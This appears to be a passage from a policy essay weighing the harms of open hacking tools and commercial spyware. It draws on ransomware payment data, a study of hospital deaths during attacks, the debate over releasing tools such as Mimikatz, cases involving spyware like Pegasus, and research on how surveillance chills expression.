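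The available counts of ransomware payments and victims cover every kind of attack, whichever tools the intruders used, so not all of the damage they measure comes from open tools. How much of that damage would remain without open tools is a separate question.

### Payments and victims

Chainalysis has traced about $820 million in ransom payments made in 2025, 8 percent less than the $892 million it has now traced for 2024. That gap may close as analysts link more addresses to ransomware gangs. The 2024 total grew this way from a first estimate of $813 million, and the company expects the 2025 total to grow too. It could reach $900 million or more.

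The number of victims claimed by ransomware gangs rose by half in 2025, according to data that Chainalysis cites from the tracking service eCrime.ch. TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds* counts 7,515 victims of 124 groups. Both numbers come from leak sites, where gangs name their victims and threaten to publish stolen files.

If attacks rose and payments didn't, a smaller share of victims must have paid or the typical payment must have shrunk. Chainalysis puts the share who paid at 28 percent, possibly the lowest ever. Its figures were 63 percent for 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*) and 78.9 percent for 2022 (Computing, *Ransomware payments at record low*). A drop of more than half in one year is suspiciously steep. If the rate depends on the number of claimed victims, inflated claims would lower it.

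The general direction is probably right, though, because Coveware has seen something similar among its own clients, without relying on the gangs' claims. In the third quarter of 2025, 23 percent of them paid, a record low at the time, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware reported another record low for the second quarter of 2026, when 15 percent of clients who faced only the publication of stolen data paid.

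Sources agree much less about the typical ransom. Their estimates of the median, which is the middle payment when all are ranked by size, differ widely.

| Source | Payments it covers | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Cryptocurrency payments it has traced | $12,738 in 2024; $59,556 in 2025 |
| FinCEN | Transactions that financial firms reported to the US Treasury, including attempted ones | $155,257 in 2024 |
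| Coveware | Payments in the cases it handles | $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 |

FinCEN's median ransom payment for 2024 is twelve times Chainalysis's. The most likely reason is that Chainalysis counts many small ransoms that banks don't notice or report. If so, Chainalysis's median may have risen fourfold in 2025 partly because small victims stopped paying, not just because gangs charged more.

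Averages are even less stable. The average payment Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2026 was about $1.9 million, up 176 percent in three months, while the median halved. A few very large payments caused the jump, many of them from law firms whose confidential files Silent Ransom had stolen.

#### What leak sites miss and overstate

Ransomware gangs use leak sites to extort victims, and they benefit from appearing active. CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) warns that its counts rest on the gangs' unverified claims and may include old, duplicated or disputed victims. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that in 2025 several groups reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites.

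Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2025) logged 684 attacks in October 2025, of which victims had confirmed 47, or about 7 percent. The other 637 may still be real, since many companies don't publicly disclose attacks unless the law requires it.

Leak sites also omit some victims, because gangs use them mainly to pressure those who haven't paid. A company that pays quickly and quietly may never appear. The sites therefore both overcount and undercount victims, and nobody knows which error is larger. An organisation hit by ransomware will almost certainly know about it, but the public learns of only some attacks.

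#### The figures for 2026

The number of claimed ransomware victims has kept rising. The security firm Black Kite counted 7,551 in the year ending in March 2026, with 60 percent more in the second half than in the first, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* reports 45 percent more attacks in 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

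The ransomware market also became more concentrated again. Police operations had scattered the big gangs, and the number of active groups reached 85 in the third quarter of 2025. *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) reports that the number had fallen to 71 by the first quarter of 2026, when the ten largest groups accounted for 71 percent of victims on leak sites.

In Coveware's cases from the spring of 2026, about three quarters of the victims had between 11 and 10,000 employees, and the median victim had 750. Chainalysis describes the attackers as opportunists who attack wherever they find an exposed service or a newly known flaw. That fits the idea that criminals choose victims by weakness and ability to pay, but there are exceptions. Silent Ransom picks law firms for their secrets, and McGlave and colleagues cite documents in which large ransomware groups planned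 to attack health care during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The losses that ransoms leave out

In 2025 a cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its production lines in several countries. The attack caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in damage, and Chainalysis calls it the costliest cyber event in British history. The damage was about three times the total of all ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year.

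Jaguar Land Rover is not publicly known to have paid a ransom. If it paid nothing, the attack added nothing to the $820 million, and payment figures could be low even in a year of such attacks. Much of the loss fell on other businesses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, the British body that produced the estimate, counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, including suppliers that had no buyer for their parts while the factories were shut.

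The case is weaker evidence about open tools. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* calls it a ransomware attack, Chainalysis calls it only a cyberattack, and neither describes the intruders' tools. The case still shows how far losses can exceed ransoms when criminals stop a large company from working, by whatever means.

Smaller attacks follow the same pattern. An attack on a major supplier of the American grocery chain Whole Foods left some shops with empty shelves for days. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had been hit, found that the median ransom payment fell while the average cost of recovery kept rising. Victims have to rebuild their systems whether or not they pay, since the decryption key only unlocks the files.

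Paying doesn't reliably protect stolen data either. When police took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete after victims paid. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue, along with the business contacts and pricing of many of Klue's clients. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted. But according to Coveware, a different criminal group turned out to have kept samples and the victims' names, so the clients still faced extortion.

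Stolen files can expose people who have never dealt with the attackers. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* counts 374 attacks on American health care organisations between 2016 and 2021, which exposed the personal health information of nearly 42 million patients. A 2025 attack on the dialysis company DaVita exposed about 2.7 million patient records. These attacks affect a great many patients, though each probably suffers much less than a journalist whose phone the police are reading.

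### What happens to hospital patients

The best evidence that ransomware kills people comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The researchers might have found no deaths, because American hospitals provide a lot of treatment that does patients no good, and a week with less of it could have been harmless.

The researchers started with the same 374 attacks on health care providers in their own database and selected the 74 that hit hospitals, which affected 163 hospitals in total. (The final analysis may include slightly fewer, because a summary table in the published appendix lists 148.) The researchers linked these attacks to bills from 2016 to 2021 for patients in traditional Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The bills show when each patient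 entered and left hospital and whether they left alive.

#### The comparison

Attacked hospitals are larger than other hospitals, and more of their patients die even in normal times, so a simple comparison of death rates would mislead. The researchers relied on the timing of attacks instead. Neprash told Tradeoffs that she got the idea from hearing Sprenger, the ransom negotiator, say that nobody could predict where an attack would hit. If the date of an attack is effectively random, a hospital can't prepare for it, and a sudden change that week was probably caused by the attack. The published study's appendix supports this assumption by showing that, among attacked hospitals, the previous week's admissions, income and deaths didn't predict when the attack came.

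To measure deaths, the researchers looked at patients who had entered hospital in the five weeks before an attack. Some were still there on the day the hospital discovered it, and the others' stays had already ended. Patients with long stays tend to be sicker, so more deaths among those still in hospital would prove nothing by themselves. The researchers therefore calculated the same gap at hospitals that weren't under attack and subtracted it:

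effect of the attack = (D₁ − D₂) − (D₃ − D₄)

D₁ is the death rate in attacked hospitals among patients who were still there when the attack began, and D₂ is the rate among those whose stays had already ended. D₃ and D₄ are the corresponding rates at the comparison hospitals. The full calculation also adjusts for differences between patients, such as age, long-term illnesses and whether they needed intensive care.

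The first comparison group consisted of similar hospitals in the same state but a different local market, because hospitals near an attacked one receive its diverted patients and are affected too. The second consisted of hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later, because they share whatever makes a hospital a target.

#### The results

The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract. In-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent among patients already admitted when the attack began.

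The appendix by Neprash and colleagues gives the numbers behind those percentages. The death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points relative to similar hospitals, compared with an average of 3.74 percent. Relative to hospitals attacked later, it rose by 1.40 points, compared with an average of 3.64 percent. The margins of error are wide, and for the 1.27-point estimate the data are compatible with a rise of about 0.4 to 2.1 points.

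The percentages divide the rise by the average death rate in the sample, but patients who were still in hospital on the day of the attack were sicker than average and would have died more often even without it. Measured against their own expected death rate, the increase is smaller, roughly a fifth or a quarter, though the number of additional deaths is the same.

The result holds up fairly well when the researchers change the method. Leaving out two large attacks on hospital chains lowers the estimates slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, although the first is then only weakly significant. In the manuscript, which compared attacked hospitals with a broader set of hospitals in the same state, the lower estimate was just 0.77 points. It is fairly safe to conclude that deaths in hospital rise, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

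Other findings in the manuscript support the view that the attacks themselves caused the deaths. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, where hospitals turned ambulances away or delayed planned care, the increase was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points. It was larger still for Black patients, at 2.20 to 2.27 points. Income from imaging fell by 44 percent in the first week, which suggests that doctors were often working without scans. Staff may also lose access to records of a patient's medicines and allergies.

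Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who would otherwise have gone to the attacked one, and the researchers found no significant rise in deaths there. Rural patients may be worse off because the next hospital is further away.

#### The missing rise in 30-day deaths

In the manuscript, McGlave and colleagues also measured deaths within 30 days, whether in hospital or after discharge, and found no rise to match the rise in hospital deaths. The published appendix neither confirms nor withdraws this finding, because it has no 30-day results for attacked hospitals, although a note under one of its tables still mentions the measure.

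One explanation is that the attacks changed when or where people died more than whether they died. A very ill patient who would have gone home or to a hospice and died a week later might instead have died in hospital, because the attack delayed the discharge or hastened the death. Deaths in hospital would then rise while deaths within 30 days stayed the same. If this fully explains the result, the attacks shortened the lives of people close to death by days or weeks, which is a smaller harm than the headline figure suggests.

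The other explanation is that the 30-day estimate is too imprecise to show the effect. In the manuscript's two comparisons, the 30-day death rate rose by 0.17 and 0.29 percentage points, with margins of error of about one point either way. Those margins are wide enough to include the manuscript's entire reported rise in hospital deaths. The 30-day result makes the number of lives lost less certain, but it doesn't show that the number was zero.

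#### How many people died

The researchers estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes the estimate without naming its source. Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase* attributes it to an earlier working version of the study.

The numbers fit that explanation. The manuscript's effects of 0.77 and 1.23 percentage points produce 42 and 67 deaths if about 5,450 patients were in hospital when the attacks began. The larger effects in the published version would produce about 69 to 76 deaths among the same number of patients. This estimate is rough because the published study uses a somewhat different sample. It also assumes that none of the additional patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon elsewhere.

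The estimate leaves out younger patients and older ones with private Medicare plans, and it stops in 2021. It also seems to exclude patients who arrived after an attack had begun. In the manuscript, their death rate also rose by about half a percentage point, but that result is harder to interpret because hospitals under attack may admit a different mix of patients. Neprash's university announced funding for the first study of the long-term effects on hospitals only in July 2026, as McDill (2026) reports in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*.

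Even a complete count wouldn't show how many of these patients died in attacks that depended on open tools, because the researchers recorded when each attack happened and how badly it disrupted care, but not which programs the intruders used.

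## How much harm would remain if the tools were held differently?

Even if investigators had found Mimikatz, the password-stealing program, in every hospital attack that Neprash and colleagues studied, they couldn't say how many patients would have lived if its author had never released it. The intruders might have used another program, paid someone to write one, or moved on to an easier target.

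Counterfactual harm is the part of a harm that would not have happened if the tool's holder had handled it differently:

counterfactual harm = harm under the actual arrangement − harm under the alternative

Keeping a tool secret can do more harm than publishing it, if publication would lead to fixes that stop more attacks than the tool makes possible. You can't tell whether this is so by counting the attacks that used a published tool, because the count includes attacks that would have happened anyway and leaves out those that better defences prevented.

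The answer also depends on which alternative we consider. Delpy could have kept Mimikatz private, sold it to vetted testers or withdrawn it after a few years. NSO could refuse to sell Pegasus to one customer, governments could shut down the whole spyware market, or someone could tell Apple about the flaws Pegasus exploits.

### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a test for whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote it for AI research but developed it partly by comparing other fields, including computer security.

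How much publication helps attackers depends on what they would have had anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. Someone else might also publish it soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason to publish, since every researcher could make the same excuse. They say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to take.

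Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Publication therefore matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A finished tool widens this zone to include people with very little skill.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if they didn't already know about it and can easily spread a good fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix.

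That conclusion fits some tools better than others. An organisation can protect itself against most of Metasploit's exploits by updating its software. A remote-control program may not exploit any flaw, since it does much the same things as an administrator's software. Defenders can learn to recognise such a program, but attackers can alter it until defenders no longer recognise it.

Keeping Mimikatz private would probably have prevented some of the harm done with it, but not all. According to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a blog post in defence of open tools, Delpy published the code after "clandestine services" stole it from him at a conference in Russia. If so, some spies would have had Mimikatz even if he hadn't published it, but most criminals wouldn't have. Publication also helped defenders. scriptjunkie's 2019 list of arguments, *Should there be restrictions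 on the release of hacking tools?*, credits Mimikatz with prompting new protections in Windows. In 2013, for instance, Microsoft released a version that by default no longer kept readable passwords in memory. But many organisations took years to replace their old versions of Windows, whereas criminals could use Mimikatz as soon as they downloaded it.

### The dispute among security professionals

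In 2019 Andrew Thompson of Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins, published an essay arguing that the unrestricted release of offensive tools has "no viable justification". He didn't object to penetration testing. Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* reproduces a post in which Thompson says that such tools serve security but that the public internet is the wrong place to release them.

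In *Security community tools help intruders*, Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer at Mandiant, argues against publishing hacking tools. Security teams try to make break-ins expensive, he explains, yet researchers do much of the intruders' development work for free. Publication also gives every criminal methods that only a few skilled groups might otherwise have had. And a program that anyone can download reveals little about who used it, which makes it harder to prosecute intruders or impose sanctions on the governments behind them.

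The usual reply is that criminals would write their own tools. daniel-infosec accepts this in *Adding to the Dialogue* but points out that they would have to pay for it, and money spent on development can't be spent on attacks. This is a good argument that publication does some harm, but it gives little idea of how much. Ransomware suppliers could add a password stealer to the programs they rent out and spread the cost over hundreds of attacks. Small gangs without a supplier would have more trouble.

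Those who favour publication also argue that testers need realistic tools and students need something to learn on. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* adds that security products easily recognise the popular tools, so intruders who use them unmodified are more likely to get caught. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* describes ethical hacking as a valuable check on companies that claim their products are secure. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it.

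These benefits don't reach everyone equally. Miessler argues that an offensive tool helps only organisations that can learn from it. He quotes a post by Bejtlich about a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 35 percent of organisations had no cybersecurity staff, though all had a chief information officer. A small clinic without such staff won't study a new tool and adjust its defences, but it may still benefit when its antivirus company or Microsoft does that work and sends out an update.

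In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sided with publishing security tools openly. Its *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* describes a general consensus among security professionals that the benefits of these tools to defenders outweigh the harms, and says that in many cases adversaries would get such tools anyway.

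CISA's view deserves some weight, because the agency helps to protect the organisations that criminals attack and has no tools to sell. But the statement reports professional opinion and doesn't measure the benefits or harms. Many of the professionals use these tools in their work, while much of the harm falls on hospitals and small companies that have no part in the discussion. The head of IBM's simulated-attack team is more guarded in the essay *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, and thinks sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, provided they consider how prominently they publish and for whom.

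Bejtlich doubts that anyone can persuade researchers to keep their tools private. He asks them instead to publish ways of detecting and blocking a tool along with it. That would take researchers relatively little work and shorten the period in which only attackers benefit, though it wouldn't do much for an organisation with no staff to follow the instructions.

### Published code inside malware

Paul Litvak, then a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, observed that very little evidence supported either side of this dispute (Litvak, 2020, in *VB2020*). He tried to supply some by searching malicious programs for published code. According to The Daily Swig (2020), he checked 80 projects against thousands of malware samples that investigators had already linked to particular groups. He then added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports.

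The two kinds of project that turned up most often were code for loading a program directly into a computer's memory, which helps the program escape antivirus scans of the disk, and remote-control tools such as Empire and Quasar.

Litvak sorted the users by skill. The least skilled copied code they barely understood, often leaving in text that gave them away. More capable groups, mostly criminals, adapted published tools and combined them with their own. The most sophisticated users, often working for states, added the code to private toolkits or used public programs selectively. Turla, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, used Metasploit to gain initial access to a network. If the attack failed, investigators would find only traces of a program anyone could have used.

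Publication probably made the most difference to the copiers, who couldn't have written the code themselves. It saved the more capable criminals time and money. Turla mainly gained a disguise, so without Metasploit it would probably still have attacked but been easier to identify. These are inferences from what each group did with the code, since Litvak's study can't show which attacks would have failed without it.

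Litvak told The Daily Swig that he was unsure whether the most complete remote-control tools do enough good to justify their release. They "pack all the features you need for your next intrusion", he said. Shevlane and Dafoe's test supports his doubt, because attackers need little skill to use such tools and defenders often have no flaw to fix. But Litvak also said that hard data on the benefits were missing.

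Defenders can also use his method to search for published code, which is hard to disguise completely. Intezer searched for one of the memory-loading libraries and found samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, that almost no security product had detected.

### When a developer withdraws a tool

DarkComet was a free program for controlling other people's Windows computers. Hackers who supported the Syrian government used it against the opposition, and EFF, an American digital rights group, found it in more than a dozen attacks. In July 2012 its French developer, Jean-Pierre Lesueur, ended the project. Help Net Security's *DarkComet RAT author ends the project* reports that he cited the many people who misused it and said he didn't want to be held accountable for them.

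Lesueur's decision to stop supporting DarkComet made little visible difference. The hackers' copies still worked, and Global Voices later described the program as still their surveillance tool of choice. They also already had a substitute, as EFF had reported in June that the same side was using Blackshades, a similar program.

The case is better evidence about withdrawing a tool than about never publishing it. Even so, Lesueur probably couldn't have prevented much of the spying by keeping DarkComet private. In *When Governments Hack Opponents*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues found two rival tools on sale, a version of Blackshades for €40 and Xtreme RAT for €350. Arabic-language hacker forums offered free pirated copies.

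Vetting buyers hasn't kept Cobalt Strike closed. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* reports that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet run pirated versions. Once customers have complete copies of a program, the developer depends on all of them to guard their copies.

### What governments would do without purchased spyware

A government that can't buy Pegasus can try another vendor. The Carnegie Endowment found that governments turned to rival products such as Predator after the United States blacklisted NSO in 2021. The Lebanese digital rights organisation SMEX (2025) names NSO, Intellexa, Cellebrite and Candiru as the companies that appear most active in the Middle East and North Africa. Governments there once favoured the Italian company Hacking Team, and their demand for such tools has continued as the suppliers have changed.

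A vendor could excuse a sale by arguing that a competitor would make it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe's answer to researchers also applies to vendors. It is better to ask what would happen if every vendor refused.

If they couldn't buy spyware, some states would build their own tools. The United Arab Emirates recruited former American intelligence operatives for surveillance work under the name Project Raven, according to the Atlantic Council. Few governments have the money and contacts to do that. The spyware market makes the most difference to governments that can afford a licence but couldn't develop a zero-click exploit themselves.

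Without any spyware, police could still seize phones, as they did in Serbia to install NoviSpy. Marczak and colleagues describe how attackers in Bahrain used a free web service that helped identify the people behind anonymous accounts that criticised the king. The attackers sent these accounts links that revealed the internet address of anyone who tapped them, and the authorities could then ask the internet provider whose connection it was.

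On 8 December 2012, an online account received a link that someone clicked once, from inside Bahrain. About 22 hours after the link was created, prosecutors had the IP address and were asking whose it was. The address led them to a 17-year-old boy, and a court sentenced him to a year in prison for insulting the king. The attack didn't use a purchased tool, so restrictions on the spyware trade would not have protected him.

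Identifying people through tracking links doesn't work on exiles, because Bahraini police can't raid a house in London or order a British internet provider to identify a customer. Marczak and colleagues found that the links went mainly to people inside Bahrain, while FinSpy, a commercial spyware program that its makers sold only to governments, went mainly to people abroad. The researchers depended on targets to send them suspicious messages, so their sample may exaggerate the split, but we would expect such a split if the attackers chose whatever worked in each place.

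Other governments have used purchased spyware across borders. Citizen Lab's *Pay No Attention to the Server Behind the Proxy* (2015) describes how the same product line infected the devices of Ethiopian dissidents in Britain and the United States. The Intercept (2014) reports attacks on members of the advocacy group Bahrain Watch in London and Washington.

Governments don't always need zero-click spyware to reach exiles. The FinSpy emails worked only if the recipient opened an attachment, and an attacker could have sent a free program the same way. Without purchased zero-click attacks, governments would be most likely to lose access to exiles who update their devices and don't open strange files. Police could still pressure their relatives at home or seize the relatives' phones, but that would give them only one side of a conversation.

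Within a government's own country, where police can already seize phones, zero-click spyware adds more secrecy than access. A student whose phone the police have taken for an hour can suspect that they got into it and warn friends, but a student whose phone is infected remotely with Pegasus has no reason to suspect anything.

A determined government may try one tool after another. In July 2012 Ahmed Mansoor, the Emirati activist, opened an email attachment that installed Hacking Team's spyware on his computer. Marczak and colleagues traced it to a server linked to the Emirati state. Some months later he received Xtreme RAT, which anyone could buy, and in 2016 he received the text messages that led to the discovery of Pegasus. Exposing one supplier didn't end the interest in him. But each change of tool put some burden on the attackers, and Xtreme RAT, the cheaper program, could do less and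 needed him to make another mistake.

### Separating the tool from its user

Researchers have documented governments using open tools and criminals using closed ones. We need both kinds of case to separate the effect of a tool from that of its user.

| | State or pro-government user | Criminal user |
|---|---|---|
| Closed tool | Pegasus in Serbia and FinSpy against Bahraini exiles: operators pick critics and read their messages | The iPhone exploit kit Coruna: thieves take cryptocurrency from people with outdated phones |
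| Open tool | DarkComet in Syria and free tracking links in Bahrain: attackers pick critics, some of whom end up in prison | Mimikatz in ransomware attacks: gangs take money from organisations with weak networks |

The harm depends much more on who uses the tool than on which tool they use. Governments and their supporters target people for their politics whether they use Pegasus or a free download. Criminals look for money and weak defences even when they have an exploit good enough for an intelligence service.

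Coruna is the clearest example, because three groups used the same exploits within a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones. In February 2025, Google caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of it against selected targets. That summer, suspected Russian spies hid it on Ukrainian websites and attacked only certain visitors from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had placed it on many fake finance sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones in any location. The program they installed searched for bank details and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

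Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit (Schneier, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). In a separate case, Uren (2025) reports in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that a former general manager at an American defence contractor sold exploit components to a Russian broker. Insiders can therefore break secrecy even at companies that work for the most careful customers.

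Evidence from Syria challenges the idea that open tools harm each victim less. The hacking campaigns there used free or cheap tools. Former detainees told several journalists, as well as Marczak and colleagues, that interrogators had confronted them with material from their own computers. One recalled a policeman mentioning a private conversation and adding, "At that time we were taking information from your laptop." Such a remark is stronger evidence of a link between spying and repression than we have for most Pegasus infections.

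Whether a tool is closed or open still affects how many people can use it and how easily its victims can protect themselves. Marczak and colleagues thought ordinary precautions and updates could have substantially limited most of the attacks they studied. Most Syrian opposition members also knew hacking was going on, so spying with open tools is not always as hidden as spying with Pegasus.

Secrecy and high prices had kept iPhone exploits away from ordinary thieves. When the Coruna exploit kit escaped, the security company iVerify called the result the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). Similarly, in 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The WannaCry ransomware then used one of them to spread around the world, even though Microsoft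 had already released a fix for the flaw.

Coruna also shows what can happen when the holder of a closed tool keeps a flaw from the company that could fix it. One of its main exploits used a flaw that Apple fixed in January 2024. The kit doesn't work on the latest version of iOS, so the thieves could rob only people who hadn't updated. If the kit's developers had reported the flaws to Apple when they found them, more iPhone owners would have had the fixes by the time the thieves used the kit.

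## Does spying on a few people weaken a whole country's politics?

Few victims of spyware are publicly known. MFRR's *Press Freedom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 36 journalists and media organisations in ten European countries that attackers targeted between January 2020 and March 2025. MFRR, a European project that monitors attacks on the press, calls this a conservative estimate. Attackers had used the spyware Graphite against at least 90 WhatsApp users, but only two journalists had come forward. Even ten times as many victims would be far fewer than the millions of patients whose records ransomware gangs have exposed.

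Hacking one person's phone may also harm others. It might frighten them into silence, deprive many people of a source or organiser they rely on, or give a government an unfair advantage in an election or a trial. All three effects are plausible, but most of the good measurements concern mass surveillance, not phone spyware.

### Fear among people who weren't hacked

The best-known measurement of a chilling effect uses Wikipedia page views. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, showing that the agency was collecting phone records and internet data on a huge scale. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined whether people then read less about terrorism. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles using a US government list of terrorism-related keywords and tracked their monthly views from January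 2012 to August 2014.

Penney estimated separate trends for the months before and after the disclosures. Views dropped immediately by about 30 percent. Without the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers in two of the months because of wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25 percent. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures, and afterward they fell by about 26,000 a month.

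It is less clear how much of the drop was due to fear. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell 15 percent at the same time, which leaves about 10 percentage points to explain. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles about domestic security, such as those on government agencies. The sensitive articles lost 26 percent of their views and the others 19 percent, although the 19 percent drop wasn't statistically significant. When he corrected for the dependence of each month's views on the previous month's, the figures were 25 and 7 percent. The additional drop for sensitive articles was therefore between 7 and 18 points. Even that may be too high, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised views of articles about terrorism shortly before the disclosures.

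Other researchers found smaller or briefer effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5 percent. Their data covered the United States and 40 of its trading partners, according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. Penney reports that Preibusch found people changed their behaviour at first, but the change "faded quickly". The disclosures probably discouraged some reading and searching, but it is uncertain for how long.

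Experiments can rule out coincidences like the Boston bombing because they assign reminders of surveillance at random. In a survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan (Karpa 2026), some participants saw a reminder that the government monitors people, some saw an assurance of privacy, and a control group saw neither. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, while the assurance had no effect. This small drop could matter more than its size suggests if the people who go quiet are those who know most about politics, as the paper's title, *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, implies.

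In a longer experiment, Festic, Buchi and colleagues randomly sent 827 people descriptions of data surveillance over six weeks. The descriptions made participants less comfortable sharing opinions and looking for information online. But people often keep doing things that make them uncomfortable, and they may get used to surveillance. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people more compliant, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored.

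#### How far this applies to spyware

The American programmes collected data on almost everyone, but a shopkeeper who avoids politics has little reason to think a government would use Pegasus on him. Spyware therefore probably frightens the general public less than mass surveillance does, and frightens journalists and activists more.

Spyware also can't frighten people who don't know about it, so much of its chilling effect must begin when researchers publish a case or Apple sends warnings. Exposure helps victims protect themselves, but people like them also learn that they could be targeted.

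The form of the surveillance may matter too. In an experiment with college students in two regions of China, the political scientist Xu Xu found that digital surveillance was less likely than in-person spying to undermine trust between people (*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, 2023). Xu's explanation is that digital surveillance doesn't involve another person intruding on someone's private life. If that is right, phone spyware may do more damage to trust than other digital surveillance, because an officer chooses the target and may read the messages.

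The evidence about spyware itself comes mostly from interviews. For *Dealing with the Black Box*, Di Salvo (2024) interviewed 14 people at European news organisations and rights groups. They worried most about the risk to journalists' sources. Some also described the paranoia of being unable to confirm or rule out an infection, which can affect even journalists who haven't been hacked. But Di Salvo chose interviewees for their expertise in spyware or digital security, and only four had a background in journalism, so many were describing other people's fears.

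Some of Di Salvo's interviewees thought any journalist could become a target, while others thought the danger was mainly to reporters who cover subjects like national security. Earlier research he reviews found that many journalists see digital security as a concern only for colleagues on sensitive stories. Any chilling effect is therefore probably uneven, but it is still worrying because the reporters with most to fear are often those investigating the government.

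PEN America, a free-expression organisation, surveyed more than 520 American writers in 2013. The Intercept (2016) reports that one in six had curbed what they wrote for fear of surveillance. The survey took place a few months after Snowden's disclosures, when the reaction to mass surveillance was at its height, and worried writers may have been more likely to respond.

### The loss of sources and organisers

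When a government hacks a reporter's phone, it invades the reporter's privacy and may also keep stories from reaching the public. Szabolcs Panyi, a Hungarian journalist targeted with Pegasus, asked, "Who the hell wants to talk to me after this?" Blueprint for Free Speech's *New research paints a bleak picture of industrial-scale surveillance threats* takes the quote from a report based on interviews with journalists and security specialists. According to that report, some reporters avoid sensitive topics or abandon investigations. The Committee to Protect Journalists heard similar accounts in several countries, and its *Zero-click spyware* describes sources who fear that talking to a reporter could expose them.

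These accounts are believable, but they don't include a count of lost sources or abandoned stories. Such a count would be hard to make, because a source who decides not to call leaves no record. The people who speak to researchers about spyware are also probably among those it has affected most.

For political organisers there are better data, though none of them measure spyware.

#### Syria: who gets killed

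In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) compared how the Syrian government killed people in different parts of the country during the civil war. She argues that a government can monitor its opponents and single out individuals if it leaves the internet on. Cutting the connection makes it harder for opponents to organise, but the government then has less information about them and its violence becomes less selective.

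In an early presentation of this research, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

These figures are shares of all killings, so they don't show that more organisers died where the internet was on. Fewer bystanders may have died there instead. The government also controlled the connection and may have cut it in places it was about to bombard. Gohdes measured internet access, so the role of surveillance is an inference.

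Gohdes's argument implies that better information could allow a government to kill fewer people while doing more damage to the opposition, so a count of victims could understate the harm. In *Repression in the Digital Age*, abuaardvark summarises her later book on Syria and Iran as showing that more information can help both protesters and the state trying to find them, while less information can lead to more state violence.

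#### China: who gets detained, and who protests

Xu (2020) examined the Golden Shield, a Chinese police system that links population databases, identity checks, internet monitoring and, in its second phase, street cameras. Because counties received the cameras at different times, Xu could compare the change in political detentions in counties that had them with the change elsewhere, using records from about 2,860 counties between 2006 and 2017.

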